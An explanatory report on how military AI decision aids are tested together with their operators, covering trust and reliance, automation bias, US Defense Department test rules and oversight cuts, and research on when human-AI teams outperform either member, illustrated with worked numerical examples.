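# Testing human-machine teams and operator reliance in military AI systems

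## What is tested when people and AI aids are tested together

An AI aid is software that detects or classifies objects, recommends a course of action or carries out part of a task. The operator is the service member who uses or supervises it. Testing the two together means having operators perform a task with the aid and judging the combined result. The practice draws on weapons testing, software engineering and the psychology of how people work with machines. Much of its current vocabulary comes from the United States Department of Defense, which published several guides to testing AI in 2024 and 2025.

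For example, an operator watches live video from a drone above a road. The aid draws a box around a vehicle and labels it a missile launcher. The vehicle may be a launcher or a timber lorry with a long load. It is heading for a wood and will be out of sight in about ten seconds. In that time the operator can accept the label and report a launcher, reject it, or use the remaining seconds to zoom in for a closer look.

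### The model, the system and the crew

The aid contains a model, a program that has learned from many labelled examples to tell launchers from other vehicles. Its developers first test the model alone. Under the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), they divide their images into training, validation and test sets, keep the test set out of training, and compare the model's labels on it with the correct ones. The most important measures here are recall, the share of real launchers that the model labels as launchers, and precision, the share of its launcher labels that are right.

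Suppose the test images show 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. The model labels 110 vehicles as launchers, and 90 of those labels are correct. Its recall is 90% and its precision is 82%. Its accuracy, the share of all 1,000 vehicles that it sorts correctly, is 97%, because most of the vehicles are not launchers and the model correctly leaves them unlabeled. A buyer told only the accuracy would not know that nearly one launcher label in five is wrong.

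The next step is a system test, in which the model runs in a ground station connected to a camera, a data link and a screen. Video may arrive late or in poor quality, and the Department of Defense gives a dirty camera lens as an example of a change that can make an AI component less effective. Components that work well alone can also behave unexpectedly once connected, so the guidance favours connecting them step by step and testing after each step. In the drone example, a system test would show whether the box appears on the right vehicle and soon enough to be useful.

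The tests described so far do not require anyone to make a decision. In a test of the crew, operators receive a mission, such as finding the launchers on a particular road that afternoon, with the accompanying radio calls and other video feeds. Testers record which vehicles the operators report. Suppose three operators use the same aid on the same 1,000 vehicles, and assume for simplicity that none of them mistakes an unlabelled lorry for a launcher.

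| What the operator does | Launchers reported, of 100 | Other vehicles reported as launchers | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every launcher label and looks for nothing else | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| Accepts 60 of the right labels and 5 of the wrong ones; spots 4 unlabelled launchers | 64 | 5 | 36 |
| Accepts 85 of the right labels and 4 of the wrong ones; spots 5 unlabelled launchers | 90 | 4 | 10 |

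The model's scores are identical in all three rows, but the results differ because the operators differ in which labels they accept and whether they keep searching on their own. A test on stored images doesn't measure either of these behaviors. If a commander plans to strike whatever the crew reports, the difference between 20 false reports and 4 is the most important result in the table.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has split its test guidance along similar lines. The frameworks that CDAO (2024) announced cover the model, systems integration, human-systems integration and operational testing. Human-systems integration means designing, testing and supporting equipment so that its real users can work with it effectively and safely. According to the Department of Defense's summary, CDAO's framework for it covers 13 topics, arranged along the "OODA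 loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a description of decision-making by the American military theorist John Boyd. Seven concern whether operators understand their surroundings and the aid, including what the aid cannot do. Trust and workload fall under deciding. The division of tasks between person and machine, ease of use, and the quality of training fall under acting.

The Systems Engineering Research Center, a university-based centre that works for the Pentagon, simulated a task involving roadside bombs, varying both the surroundings and how the human and the AI worked together (SERC, 2025). The working arrangement, the surroundings and the combination of the two each had a statistically significant effect on performance. Enlarging the map while holding the density of bombs constant greatly changed how some arrangements compared with others. The performance of the combined systems also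 did not fall between the cases that the researchers had expected to bound it. A simulation of one task cannot establish how large such effects are in the field, but it gives a reason to doubt that testers can predict a team's performance by averaging what the person and the machine do separately.

### Developmental and operational tests

Defence programmes also classify tests by purpose. Developmental tests take place while engineers are still designing the system. Their purpose is to find faults, check the product against its specifications and contract, and help the programme manager decide whether to continue. They include tests of the model on stored images and most early tests of the assembled system.

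An operational test determines whether a system works in service. American law (text on govinfo) defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat by "typical military users", together with the evaluation of the results. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), on the Department of the Air Force, describes it as measuring whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system in the environment where the force plans to use it. For the drone aid, an engineer might confirm in a developmental test that labels appear within half a second. An operational test would put ordinary drone crews on a realistic mission, with decoys, bad weather and an opponent who hides the launchers.

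The two overlap. CDAO counts any test under realistic mission conditions as operational testing, at any stage, and urges developers to put aids in front of real users early and often. Early testing helps because a formal operational test usually comes late, when changes are expensive, and money and staff limit how many missions a crew can fly in it. With conventional equipment, testers can often predict performance between the few points they have tried. CDAO regards that assumption as false for AI, because a small change in the input can change the output and because developers retrain models often. Strictly, an operational test of the drone aid gives evidence only about the version the crews used, in weather and terrain similar to what they had.

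### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In everyday speech, people use "trust" for three different things that testers need to separate. Trust is the operator's belief that they can depend on the aid when the situation is uncertain or risky. Trustworthiness is the degree to which the aid justifies that belief in the conditions at hand. Reliance is behaviour, so an operator who accepts the aid's "launcher" label and reports a launcher has relied on the aid, whatever they think of it.

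In the drone example, the operator's trust in the aid, the operator's reliance on it and the aid's trustworthiness may not match. An operator who has little trust in the aid may still accept its label because the vehicle is about to vanish and there is no time to form an independent view. Another may trust the aid completely but hold back the report because the unit's procedures call for a second sensor. If the developers trained the aid mostly on daylight images, it may be trustworthy at noon but not at dusk, while the operator's trust in it stays the same all day. A questionnaire measures trust and a log of button presses measures reliance, so a tester who has only one of them can easily draw the wrong conclusion about what the other measures.

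Calibrated trust is trust and reliance that match how well the aid performs in the conditions at hand. Useful calibration requires telling the right labels from the wrong ones, or at least knowing the conditions in which wrong ones become common. An operator who accepts 82% of the labels of an aid that is right 82% of the time may seem perfectly calibrated, but if that operator chooses the labels at random, they will accept about 74 of the 90 right labels and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. They will then find fewer launchers than the colleague who accepts everything, with almost as many false reports.

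Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, sort the influences on an operator's trust and reliance into the person's experience and confidence, the system's design (including how it presents information), and the organisation's rules and habits. The people who build the aid control only the system's design.

### Accepting too much and accepting too little

Over-reliance is accepting the aid's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. In the table, the first operator over-relies 20 times by reporting ordinary vehicles, and the second under-relies 30 times by rejecting correct labels. The harm from each error depends on the mission. A false report may lead to an attack on a timber lorry, while rejecting a correct label may leave a launcher free to fire.

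Both terms describe single acts. Automation bias is a tendency behind such acts, that of favouring a machine's output over one's own checking or contrary evidence. Kahn and colleagues divide its results into two types. An error of omission happens when a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The first operator makes ten of these errors by passing over launchers that carry no label. An error of commission happens when a person follows a wrong output, as when the operator reports the lorry. Both types also occur outside the armed forces and with systems that don't use AI. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the British Post Office, where people accepted the errors of a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence against them, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement.

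An operator's accepting one wrong label does not establish automation bias. If the video is blurred and the aid has been right all week, accepting its label may be the best choice available, even if the label turns out to be false. To establish bias, a tester has to show a pattern, for instance that operators accept wrong labels they would have recognised as wrong without the aid. This requires a comparison with operators who work unaided, which many tests do not include.

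Complacency, a related term, means reduced monitoring of an aid that has worked well so far. Kahn and colleagues describe the first fatal American accident involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, in which the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency: people reject a machine's advice even when following it would be better. The second operator in the table may have this tendency, perhaps after seeing the aid make an obvious mistake. The Department of Defense defines automation bias as a consistent tendency to overestimate *or* underestimate the dependability of automated systems, which includes part of what others call aversion, although its list of measures for operators also has a separate entry for aversion. Kahn and colleagues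 use the term more narrowly and treat harm from a bias against automation as a separate case. The narrower meaning is more useful for testing because the two problems need different remedies. Training that teaches the first operator to doubt the aid would worsen the second operator's performance.

### Workload and situation awareness

Whether an operator checks a label also depends on how much else they have to do. Workload is the mental effort, physical effort and time a task demands, relative to what the person has available. An operator watching one video feed may have time to zoom in, but the same operator with four feeds and a radio call may accept the label because checking it would mean abandoning something else. CDAO therefore advises testers to measure workload in abnormal as well as routine conditions, as far as safety allows. An aid may lower the workload of searching but raise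 the workload of checking, so testers cannot assume that it reduces the operator's total workload.

Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is going on, and researchers commonly divide it into three levels. The first is perceiving what is present, such as a long vehicle, two people beside it and a wood ahead. The second is understanding what it means, for example that the vehicle has stopped where a launcher crew would want to set up. The third is projecting what will happen next, such as that the vehicle will be under the trees in ten seconds. An aid that labels vehicles helps mainly with the first level and part of the second, but it can also harm awareness at those levels if operators look only at the labeled boxes. The Department of Defense warns that service members often lose engagement with their work as AI takes over tasks, and an operator who has stopped following the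 scene will find it hard to notice that a label makes no sense.

### When an operator and a machine form a team

Official documents often speak of "human-machine teams". In work for the Pentagon's operational test office, researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that advises the US government, set three conditions for using the term (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021, *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*). The human and the machine must pursue the same goal, both must affect the current state of the problem, and they must coordinate their actions. A person and a robot that search separate halves of a disaster area without any contact share a goal and both change the situation, but they are not a team because they don't coordinate.

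Wojton and colleagues describe a tool as a machine that handles inputs rather than goals, needs direct instruction and completes only the functions assigned to it. The drone aid closely fits this description. It takes in video and puts out labels, and the labels would be the same if the mission changed from finding launchers to protecting a convoy. It does not steer the drone or adjust its behaviour when the operator is busy. A label arguably affects the state of the problem by changing what the operator knows, but the aid still fails the first and third conditions. Most aids that armed forces now use to detect objects, rank options or issue warnings are also tools, because people use them and the machine has no part in organising the work. The description would no longer fit if the software took the order to search a road, flew the drone itself, kept one vehicle in view while the operator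 examined another, and handed over the cases it could not settle.

Not everyone defines a team this way. *Topological Modeling of Human-Machine Teams* (Lillard, Wilkins and colleagues, 2022), also from IDA, requires only at least one human and one machine that function collaboratively towards a common objective, which could loosely cover the drone aid. The Department of Defense goes further, holding that people once treated machines simply as tools, but that contemporary AI has brought a different kind of teaming because machines now have some degree of agency. That is a fair description of a self-flying drone but an exaggeration for software that labels images.

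Whether an aid is called a tool or a teammate affects how it is tested. Wojton and colleagues think that existing methods work well for characterising people using tools, but that a true team requires measures of each member and of the team itself, such as how tasks move between members. If testers called every labelling aid a teammate, they would look for coordination that the software cannot perform. But tests of an aid classed as a tool should still include the operator, as the three rows of the table show.

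### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on how operators use aids comes from very different sources. Laws and official guidance record what programmes ought to test, not whether they do. Theory explains how a crew might fail but not how often. Accident reports describe real failures in great detail, but investigators seldom examine uneventful days, so the reports don't show how often crews handled the same situation correctly. Experiments in laboratories and simulators can isolate a cause, because researchers decide who gets which aid and know the right answer to every case, but nobody's life depends on the result. Field trials use real equipment and real crews, usually for a small number of runs. In war the stakes are real, but it is hard to learn whether a suspected launcher was one, and the people who know may have reasons to keep it secret.

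## What defence acquisition rules require

American defence procurement treated operators as part of a weapon's performance long before it dealt with AI. In the 1980s the US Army started MANPRINT ("manpower and personnel integration") because it was buying equipment that needed more soldiers, or more highly skilled ones, than it could supply. Programme managers had to work out early in the design who would operate and repair a new weapon, how many people were needed and what training they would need. The Pentagon later extended the idea to all the services as human-systems integration (HSI). *Human Systems Integration* (Schwartz, Handley and colleagues) describes the aim as optimising hardware, software and people together.

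The rules on human systems integration (HSI) became firmer over time. The Department of Defense's *Human Systems Integration*, an archived page, shows that HSI had its own enclosure in the main acquisition instruction by 2015. Congress then ordered the Secretary of Defense to coordinate and manage HSI across acquisition programmes, in a provision that DeLuca quotes in briefing slides. The current rule, DoD Instruction 5000.95, dates from 2022.

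The instruction divides HSI into seven domains, which the department, now renamed the Department of War, lists on its own page about the discipline, the Department of War's *Human Systems Integration*. For the drone aid that labels missile launchers, they would raise questions like these:

- Human factors engineering: does the box around the vehicle hide the detail that the operator needs to see?
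- Manpower: how many operators does each ground station need?
- Personnel: what aptitude and experience should they have?
- Training: do they learn when the labels are likely to be wrong?
- Safety and occupational health: does a long shift at the screen harm them?
- Force protection and survivability: can an enemy find and attack the station?
- Habitability: are the working and living conditions good enough for people to do the job?

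Treating the domains together matters because a gain in one often means a loss in another. If the aid allows one operator to watch four video feeds, the force saves manpower, but that operator has less time to check each label. No domain specifically covers whether operators believe the machine, so reliance falls mostly under human factors engineering and training.

A company developing the aid meets these rules through its contract. SAE International's *Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023) lists the human systems integration (HSI) work that defence contractors should do, as numbered requirements that the buyer tailors to the type, phase and complexity of the programme. How much a company does for operators therefore depends heavily on what the programme office writes into the contract. A joint working group that the services chartered in 2012 also listed the discipline's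 own needs, which included standard practices across the services, tools for early analysis and career paths for HSI staff.

### The 2024 manual on operational tests of AI

Human systems integration (HSI) covers a system's whole design, while two documents of 9 December 2024 deal with the operational test itself. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), testers must evaluate a system that represents what the force will field, with trained operators, in realistic conditions that include extreme environments and enemy action. "Trained" operators is a looser requirement than the "typical military users" in American law, because a hand-picked expert crew is also trained.

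The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Both documents bind the armed services, although the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's senior official for such tests, can approve exceptions to the manual for programmes under the director's oversight. Paragraph 3.3 of the manual lists eight matters that testers must consider under "human-machine integration". The right-hand column below illustrates how they might apply to the drone aid.

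| Item | What testers evaluate | In the drone example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Tasks | What the system, including the human, is meant to do, how, and what might prevent it | Who searches, who confirms and who reports |
| (b) Usability | The interface and the user's experience of it | Whether the operator can reject a label quickly |
| (c) Accuracy, response time and workload | How often the system performs its assigned tasks and unintended ones, how fast it responds, how much work it can handle | Right and wrong labels, the delay before a box appears, the number of vehicles the aid can label at once |
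| (d) Predictability | How well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including outside its expected performance envelope | Whether operators know that labels get worse at dusk |
| (e) Confidence | Whether confidence exists between user and system, and whether the user can interpret its decisions | Whether operators believe the labels and can tell why a lorry received one |
| (f) Unexpected behaviour | Whether users can recognise it and react in time to prevent a bad outcome | Whether operators catch a wrong label before they report a launcher |
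| (g) Support | The instructions and resources that users receive | Handbooks, training material and help with faults |
| (h) Teaming | The operational effectiveness and suitability of the human-machine teaming | How many launchers crew and aid find together, and at what cost in false reports |

Items (d) and (f) come closest to the problem of over-reliance. They are also hard to test, because an operator can catch an error only if the aid makes one. The model in the first section wrongly labelled 20 of every 1,000 ordinary vehicles as launchers. A crew that met 50 vehicles on a test mission would see about one wrong label, and might see none. The department partly addresses this by requiring a programme's test plan to include simulation to support the evaluation of human-machine teaming and of rare and dangerous conditions. In a simulator, testers can plant as many wrong labels as they need.

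Item (e) is weaker because testers are to evaluate whether operators have confidence in the aid, not whether the aid deserves it. If an operator accepted every label, a tester who read the item literally would count that confidence as a good result. Item (c) uses "workload" for how much work the system can handle, and none of the eight items mentions the operator's workload. That is covered in a general paragraph elsewhere, under which testing will involve "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of human operators". The department does not specify the assessments there, and it names no questionnaire or scale for trust.

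The eight items also contain no pass mark and do not call for a comparison with operators who work unaided. There is a reasonable case for leaving these out, because the manual has to cover both missile-warning systems and software that schedules repairs, and a single threshold for both would make little sense. But the omission leaves the hard choices to each programme. A programme's test plan must "include the human-machine teaming evaluation strategy", but the manual gives no further detail on what the strategy should contain. A programme could therefore comply with either a controlled experiment on reliance or a questionnaire at the end of the last mission.

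The requirements for data are much more detailed. The manual separates training, validation and test data from a further, independent set, which testers must keep from the developers and which should include examples unlike those the model learned from. It has no equivalent rule for people, such as a requirement to test with crews who took no part in developing the aid. Testers must also define what makes a test adequate. The manual's two example criteria are how much the dataset differs from the training data and how well it matches the real environment, so a programme could meet both with only a few operators.

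Testing must continue after the system enters service. The programme manager must set criteria for retesting, and testers must help evaluate changes caused by model updates or by drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions move away from the training data. These rules matter for operators as well as for the model, because a crew that learned that the old version failed at dusk may doubt correct labels from its replacement or miss a new weakness.

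The manual "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI", though the department says it will update the text when test procedures for them mature. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding sequences of actions that lead to a goal, while generative AI produces new text or images. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the drone aid does. The exclusion is not entirely consistent, since the department also tells testers to plan for "hallucinations", a term for generated content that is false or nonsensical.

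### Guidance that programmes may decline

Much of the detail missing from the manual is in non-binding documents. CDAO published its HSI test framework in May 2024 as guidance, and Instruction 5000.98 also gives CDAO an advisory role in testing, which is to issue guidance, methods and best practices. In the framework, CDAO criticises programmes for often treating HSI as an afterthought and reducing it to "surveys" and "interviews". This matters for reliance because a survey records only what operators think of the aid.

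The framework's 13 concepts include several that the manual's eight items lack, such as the operator's workload and the operator's understanding of the surroundings, as distinct from understanding the aid. A programme that used the framework would collect better evidence on both than one that did only what the manual requires.

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on developmental tests of AI turned CDAO's concepts into a table of recommended actions for a test strategy. It also named calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas where early testing will be critical to avoid costly rework. Calibrated trust is the useful form of trust to test, and item (e) of the manual misses it. The department wants testers to help shape a system's "concept of employment", the description of how units will use it, while developers are still working on the model. That could affect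 what later tests can measure, because if the concept requires crews to use the system, their use of it reveals little about their trust in it.

The guidebook does not focus on "procedural AI", software that follows rules written by people, because ordinary software testing methods suit it. That is sound for testing the software, but the problem of operator reliance is much the same for both kinds of AI, since people can over-rely on a rule-based warning system as easily as on a trained model. Later editions are to cover generative AI and treat reinforcement learning more fully.

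A second guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), followed in September. It covers machines that act physically and independently, such as a drone that flies itself. The department observes that when no human controls such a machine, responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Among the main difficulties of testing these machines, it lists that its models and measures of human-autonomy teaming are "not yet comprehensive or mature". Under the manual issued nine months earlier, every programme already had to have a strategy for evaluating teaming, although the department had not settled on how to do this.

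The September guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act. The drone aid only labels vehicles, so the manual and the February guidebook cover it but the September one does not. Neither the manual nor the September guidebook would cover an assistant built on a large language model that read intelligence reports and suggested which road to search, and the February guidebook would not cover it until a later edition. If the department bought the assistant through the normal acquisition system, Instruction 5000.98 would still require an operational test with trained operators. The eight items on human-machine integration would not apply, even though an operator might find a fluent written recommendation harder to check than a box on a screen.

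### Britain and NATO

Britain's Ministry of Defence has a comparable discipline called human factors integration, with its own defence standard. In November 2024 it also issued a directive on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936. NATO differs because its members buy most of their own equipment. Its 2021 principles for responsible use of AI cover reliability, traceability and the ability to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways, but they leave test design to each country.

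In *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), a group of researchers from several countries, describe what a shared approach would need. They start from the Blueprint for Action, a statement from an international summit on military AI that year, under which humans must remain responsible for the use and effects of these systems. They argue that testing must involve human users throughout a system's life, and that traditional human factors methods need adapting because AI systems require monitoring after deployment. The American manual also covers monitoring after deployment, at least for the model and the system as a whole. It is less definite about involving users throughout, since most of its instructions on users concern the operational test.

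### Which rules still apply in late 2026

Less than six months later, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the office that wrote the manual to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. It had previously had 94 people, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). In his memorandum of 27 May 2025, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth described some of the office's functions as redundant, said they slowed the delivery of weapons, and put the savings at more than $300 million a year. He also ended contractor support within seven days, though the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days. That support included the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose researchers had worked out for the office when a person and a machine count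 as a team.

Hegseth did not cancel any test instruction in the memorandum, and the documents appear to remain in effect. In March 2026 DOT&E's web page *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* still presented the instruction with its five manuals, including the one on AI. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* listed the instruction and the February guidebook in June. The department's HSI page cited Instruction 5000.95 in May, and CDAO's announcement of its frameworks was still online in July. These listings are good evidence that nobody had withdrawn the documents by those dates, but they don't show how strictly anyone applies them.

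In March 2026 the Pentagon added a volume on cyber testing to its 5000 series (Jamison 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*), and in April it amended its instruction on the wider acquisition framework (AFACPO, *New DoWI 5000.02 incorporated into Modernization Process Model v26.04.17*). In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had made 13 recommendations on weapons testing policy. These included requiring testers to help shape acquisition strategies and providing for continuing input from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to GAO, as of March 2026 officials planned a larger revision of the test and systems engineering policies by the end of the year. That revision could make early contact with users, which CDAO and the guidebooks already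 recommend, mandatory.

Oversight of testing has weakened more than the rules themselves. A GAO audit, cited in an August 2026 letter from members of the congressional armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), found that the test office's authorised civilian posts had fallen from 126 to 30, and the programmes under its oversight from 265 to 173. A programme that leaves the oversight list must still follow the manual, but the director no longer reviews its test plans or reports independently on its results. The service that wants the system tests it through its own test agency.

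The audit also found that some remaining staff had taken on programmes in areas where they lacked expertise. These findings come from GAO rather than from the letter's signatories, who oppose the cuts and want Hegseth to reverse them. An official with no background in human factors would find it hard to judge whether a strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming goes beyond a questionnaire. In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress required the office's budget to be sufficient for its duties.

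The instructions and guidebooks set out what the Pentagon asks programmes to test, but they don't include how many programmes have written a teaming evaluation strategy, how many operators took part in tests, or whether a test ever led to a change in an aid. Outsiders depend on test reports for that information, and the most accessible were the operational test office's unclassified annual reports. According to the letter, all of them had disappeared from the office's website by 31 July 2026.

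## How a team can fail when operator and machine each pass

The 2024 manual requires a programme to document its model's accuracy in detail but largely lets it decide how to evaluate the crew. The programme might test the aid on stored data and its operators on target recognition, and find that both pass. The crew can still perform badly, as a short calculation shows.

### Checked and unchecked flags

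An airbase uses an AI aid to screen objects that its sensors pick up nearby, mostly birds and hobby drones. Of 1,000 objects, 50 are hostile drones. The aid flags 90% of the hostile objects and 5% of the rest. Operators who check flagged objects confirm 80% of the hostile ones and 10% of the harmless ones.

The aid therefore flags 45 of the 50 hostile objects and, on average, 47.5 of the 950 harmless ones. Suppose the operator checks every flag and the operator's errors are independent of the aid's, so that the objects that mislead the aid are no harder for the operator than any others. The operator then confirms 36 hostile objects (80% of 45) and about 5 harmless ones (10% of 47.5).

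Now suppose the operator accepts 80% of the flags without checking them. This confirms 36 hostile and 38 harmless objects. Checking the remaining 20% adds about 7 hostile objects and 1 harmless one, for a total of about 43 and 39. The share of confirmed objects that are really hostile falls from 88% to 53%, although neither component's score has changed. The result depends on the fraction of flags the operator checks, which neither test measures.

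The crew whose operator checks less catches about 7 more hostile drones but also confirms about 34 more harmless objects, so it does better if the base considers a missed drone more than about five times as bad as a false confirmation. That weighting might be reasonable if the response is to jam a radio signal, but it would be hard to justify if the response is to fire a missile near a civilian flight path. Testers need to settle how much worse a missed drone is than a false confirmation before they can say which crew passed.

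The operator may also have too little time to check more. If each check takes 20 seconds, checking all the flags takes about 31 minutes. In a six-minute raid, the operator can check 18, or about one in five. A test that spread the same objects over an afternoon would give the operator time to check everything.

### Errors that operator and aid share

Assuming that the operator and the aid make errors independently is optimistic, because a bird that looks like a drone to the model in a blurred image may also look like one to a person. Suppose the operator's 10% error rate was measured on all 950 harmless objects, for a total of 95 errors. If 24 of those errors fall on objects that the aid also flagged, the operator confirms about half of the false flags instead of a tenth. The crew then reports 24 harmless objects instead of 5, even though the operator checked every flag and neither error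 rate changed. If an enemy designed decoys that fooled both the aid and the operator, checking might remove none of the false flags.

Shared misses do less damage when the operator examines only flagged objects, because the operator never examines the targets the aid missed. They matter more if the operator also searches the unflagged objects. That search would find four of the five drones the aid missed if the operator's errors were independent of the aid's, but none if the operator had all the aid's blind spots.

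Testers can detect this overlap only if they score the person and the aid on the same objects and compare the errors one by one. A second copy of the aid wouldn't provide an independent check either. Researchers at IDA warn that autonomous machines that share their design and training are likely to fail in identical ways.

### What a flag means when targets are rare

An operator can't judge from the aid's two rates alone how likely a flag is to be right, because that also depends on how common hostile objects are. The table uses the example's rates, with errors assumed to be independent, and changes only the number of hostile objects.

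| Hostile objects among 1,000 | Flags | Share of flags that are hostile | Confirmed if the operator checks every flag | Confirmed if the operator accepts 80% unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 95% | 360 hostile, 3 harmless | 432 hostile, 21 harmless |
| 50 | 93 | 49% | 36 hostile, 5 harmless | 43 hostile, 39 harmless |
| 10 | 59 | 15% | 7 hostile, 5 harmless | 9 hostile, 41 harmless |

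If half of the objects in a test are hostile, accepting most flags unchecked looks like an excellent habit, because the crew finds 72 more drones with only 18 more false confirmations. At a base where one object in a hundred is hostile, the same habit means that more than four in five confirmed objects are harmless. This calculation assumes that operators stay equally good at recognising drones when they hardly ever see one, which may be optimistic.

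### When a team can beat both its members

Outperforming an unaided operator is a weak test of a human-machine team. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that a person whose aid is more accurate than they are can improve simply by always following it, which raises the question of why the person is needed, apart from legal and ethical reasons. A stricter test is whether the team outperforms both the person alone and the aid alone.

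In the airbase example, the team can make more errors than the aid alone. Counting misses and false confirmations equally, the aid alone makes about 53 errors. An operator who examined all 1,000 objects without the aid, at the same rates, would make 105. If the operator checks every flag and the operator's errors are independent of the aid's, the team makes about 19. But if the operator confirmed all the aid's false flags, the total could rise to about 62.

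Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out how the benefit depends on the two members' abilities and the overlap between their judgements. Let a_H and a_M stand for how well the human and the machine separate the right label from the wrong ones, measured against the random variation in their judgements. Let ρ be the correlation between those judgements. If the variation is equal for both, the strength of the best statistical combination is:

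r = √[(a_H² + a_M² − 2ρ·a_H·a_M) / (1 − ρ²)]

If operator and machine each have a strength of 1 and the correlation is 0.4, their combined strength is about 1.20. At a correlation of 0.7, it is only about 1.08. A large gap in ability also removes the benefit. When the weaker member's strength divided by the stronger's equals the correlation, the formula gives a combined strength equal to the stronger member's alone.

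Steyvers and colleagues then tested the model on 4,800 images, some of them heavily distorted. People chose a label and rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and software combined their answers with those of image-recognition networks. The correlation between a person and a network was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two networks. A person paired with a network often did better than either two people or two networks, although a person paired with a weak network did not always do better than two people.

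The software did the weighting, so the participants did not have to decide whether to accept a machine's answer. An operator in a live crew has to do the weighting mentally, usually without knowing the correlation or how reliable the aid is on the image at hand. So a live crew also needs some way of telling whether the operator or the aid is more likely to be right in each case.

### What experiments on human-AI combinations have found

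Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered experiments that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They screened 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept 74, which contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. They expressed each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary.

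Human-machine combinations did better than people working alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the human or machine was better alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was 0.27 on decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. On tasks where people created something, such as text or an image, there was a gain of 0.19, which could have been due to chance.

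Whether the human or the AI was stronger made a larger difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did much worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One included study used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy for different tasks. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. Those identifying fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have reached by accepting its every answer. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine, but the pooled data do not test this.

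The result is uncomfortable for armed forces, which most want to buy aids that outperform their operators and usually rely on a human to make the final decision as a safeguard. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. However, the experiments scored only task performance, and a force may keep a human in charge for legal or ethical reasons. The participants that Vaccaro and colleagues describe were doctors, students and online workers, and the effects varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to how a particular air-defence crew would perform.

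Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, challenged the pessimistic reading. They recoded all 74 studies and found that participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 studies included conditions with feedback. In those conditions the human-AI team did slightly better than the better of the two working alone (g = 0.12), and in conditions without feedback it did worse (g = −0.17). Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them was weak.

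Feedback appeared to matter more where the AI also explained its answers. With feedback and explanations, the estimate was 0.30, and with explanations alone it was −0.31. But none of the studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the studies that offered it may have differed in other ways. The critique is a good reason to let operators practise before a test, but it is less reassuring about war, where a crew may never learn whether the object it reported was hostile.

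Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated their 2024 meta-analysis with experiments on generative AI. They used AI agents to search for papers and extract the data, and checked small samples themselves. Across 420 papers, the combinations again beat people alone (g = 0.53) and again fell short of the better of the two alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes allowed the second comparison. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis could not establish this pattern because only three of its experiments had such a design. The update excludes simple classifiers, so the 2024 analysis is closer to the military's detection aids.

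### How crews and aids fail together

An unchecked flag is only one way for a team to fail. Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003, and the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. These are the best-known military cases in which investigators had to look at how crew and equipment worked together. The invented examples below separate failures that often occur together in practice.

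**Leftover tasks.** Engineers automate the parts of a job that they can and leave the rest to the operator. Suppose a soldier checking road images for mines is right 80% of the time in a qualification test, with 95% accuracy on the easy two-thirds of the images and 50% on the hard third. If an aid handles the easy images and passes on the others, the soldier's accuracy on the remaining work is 50%. The test result was accurate for the full set of images, but the soldier now checks only the hard ones.

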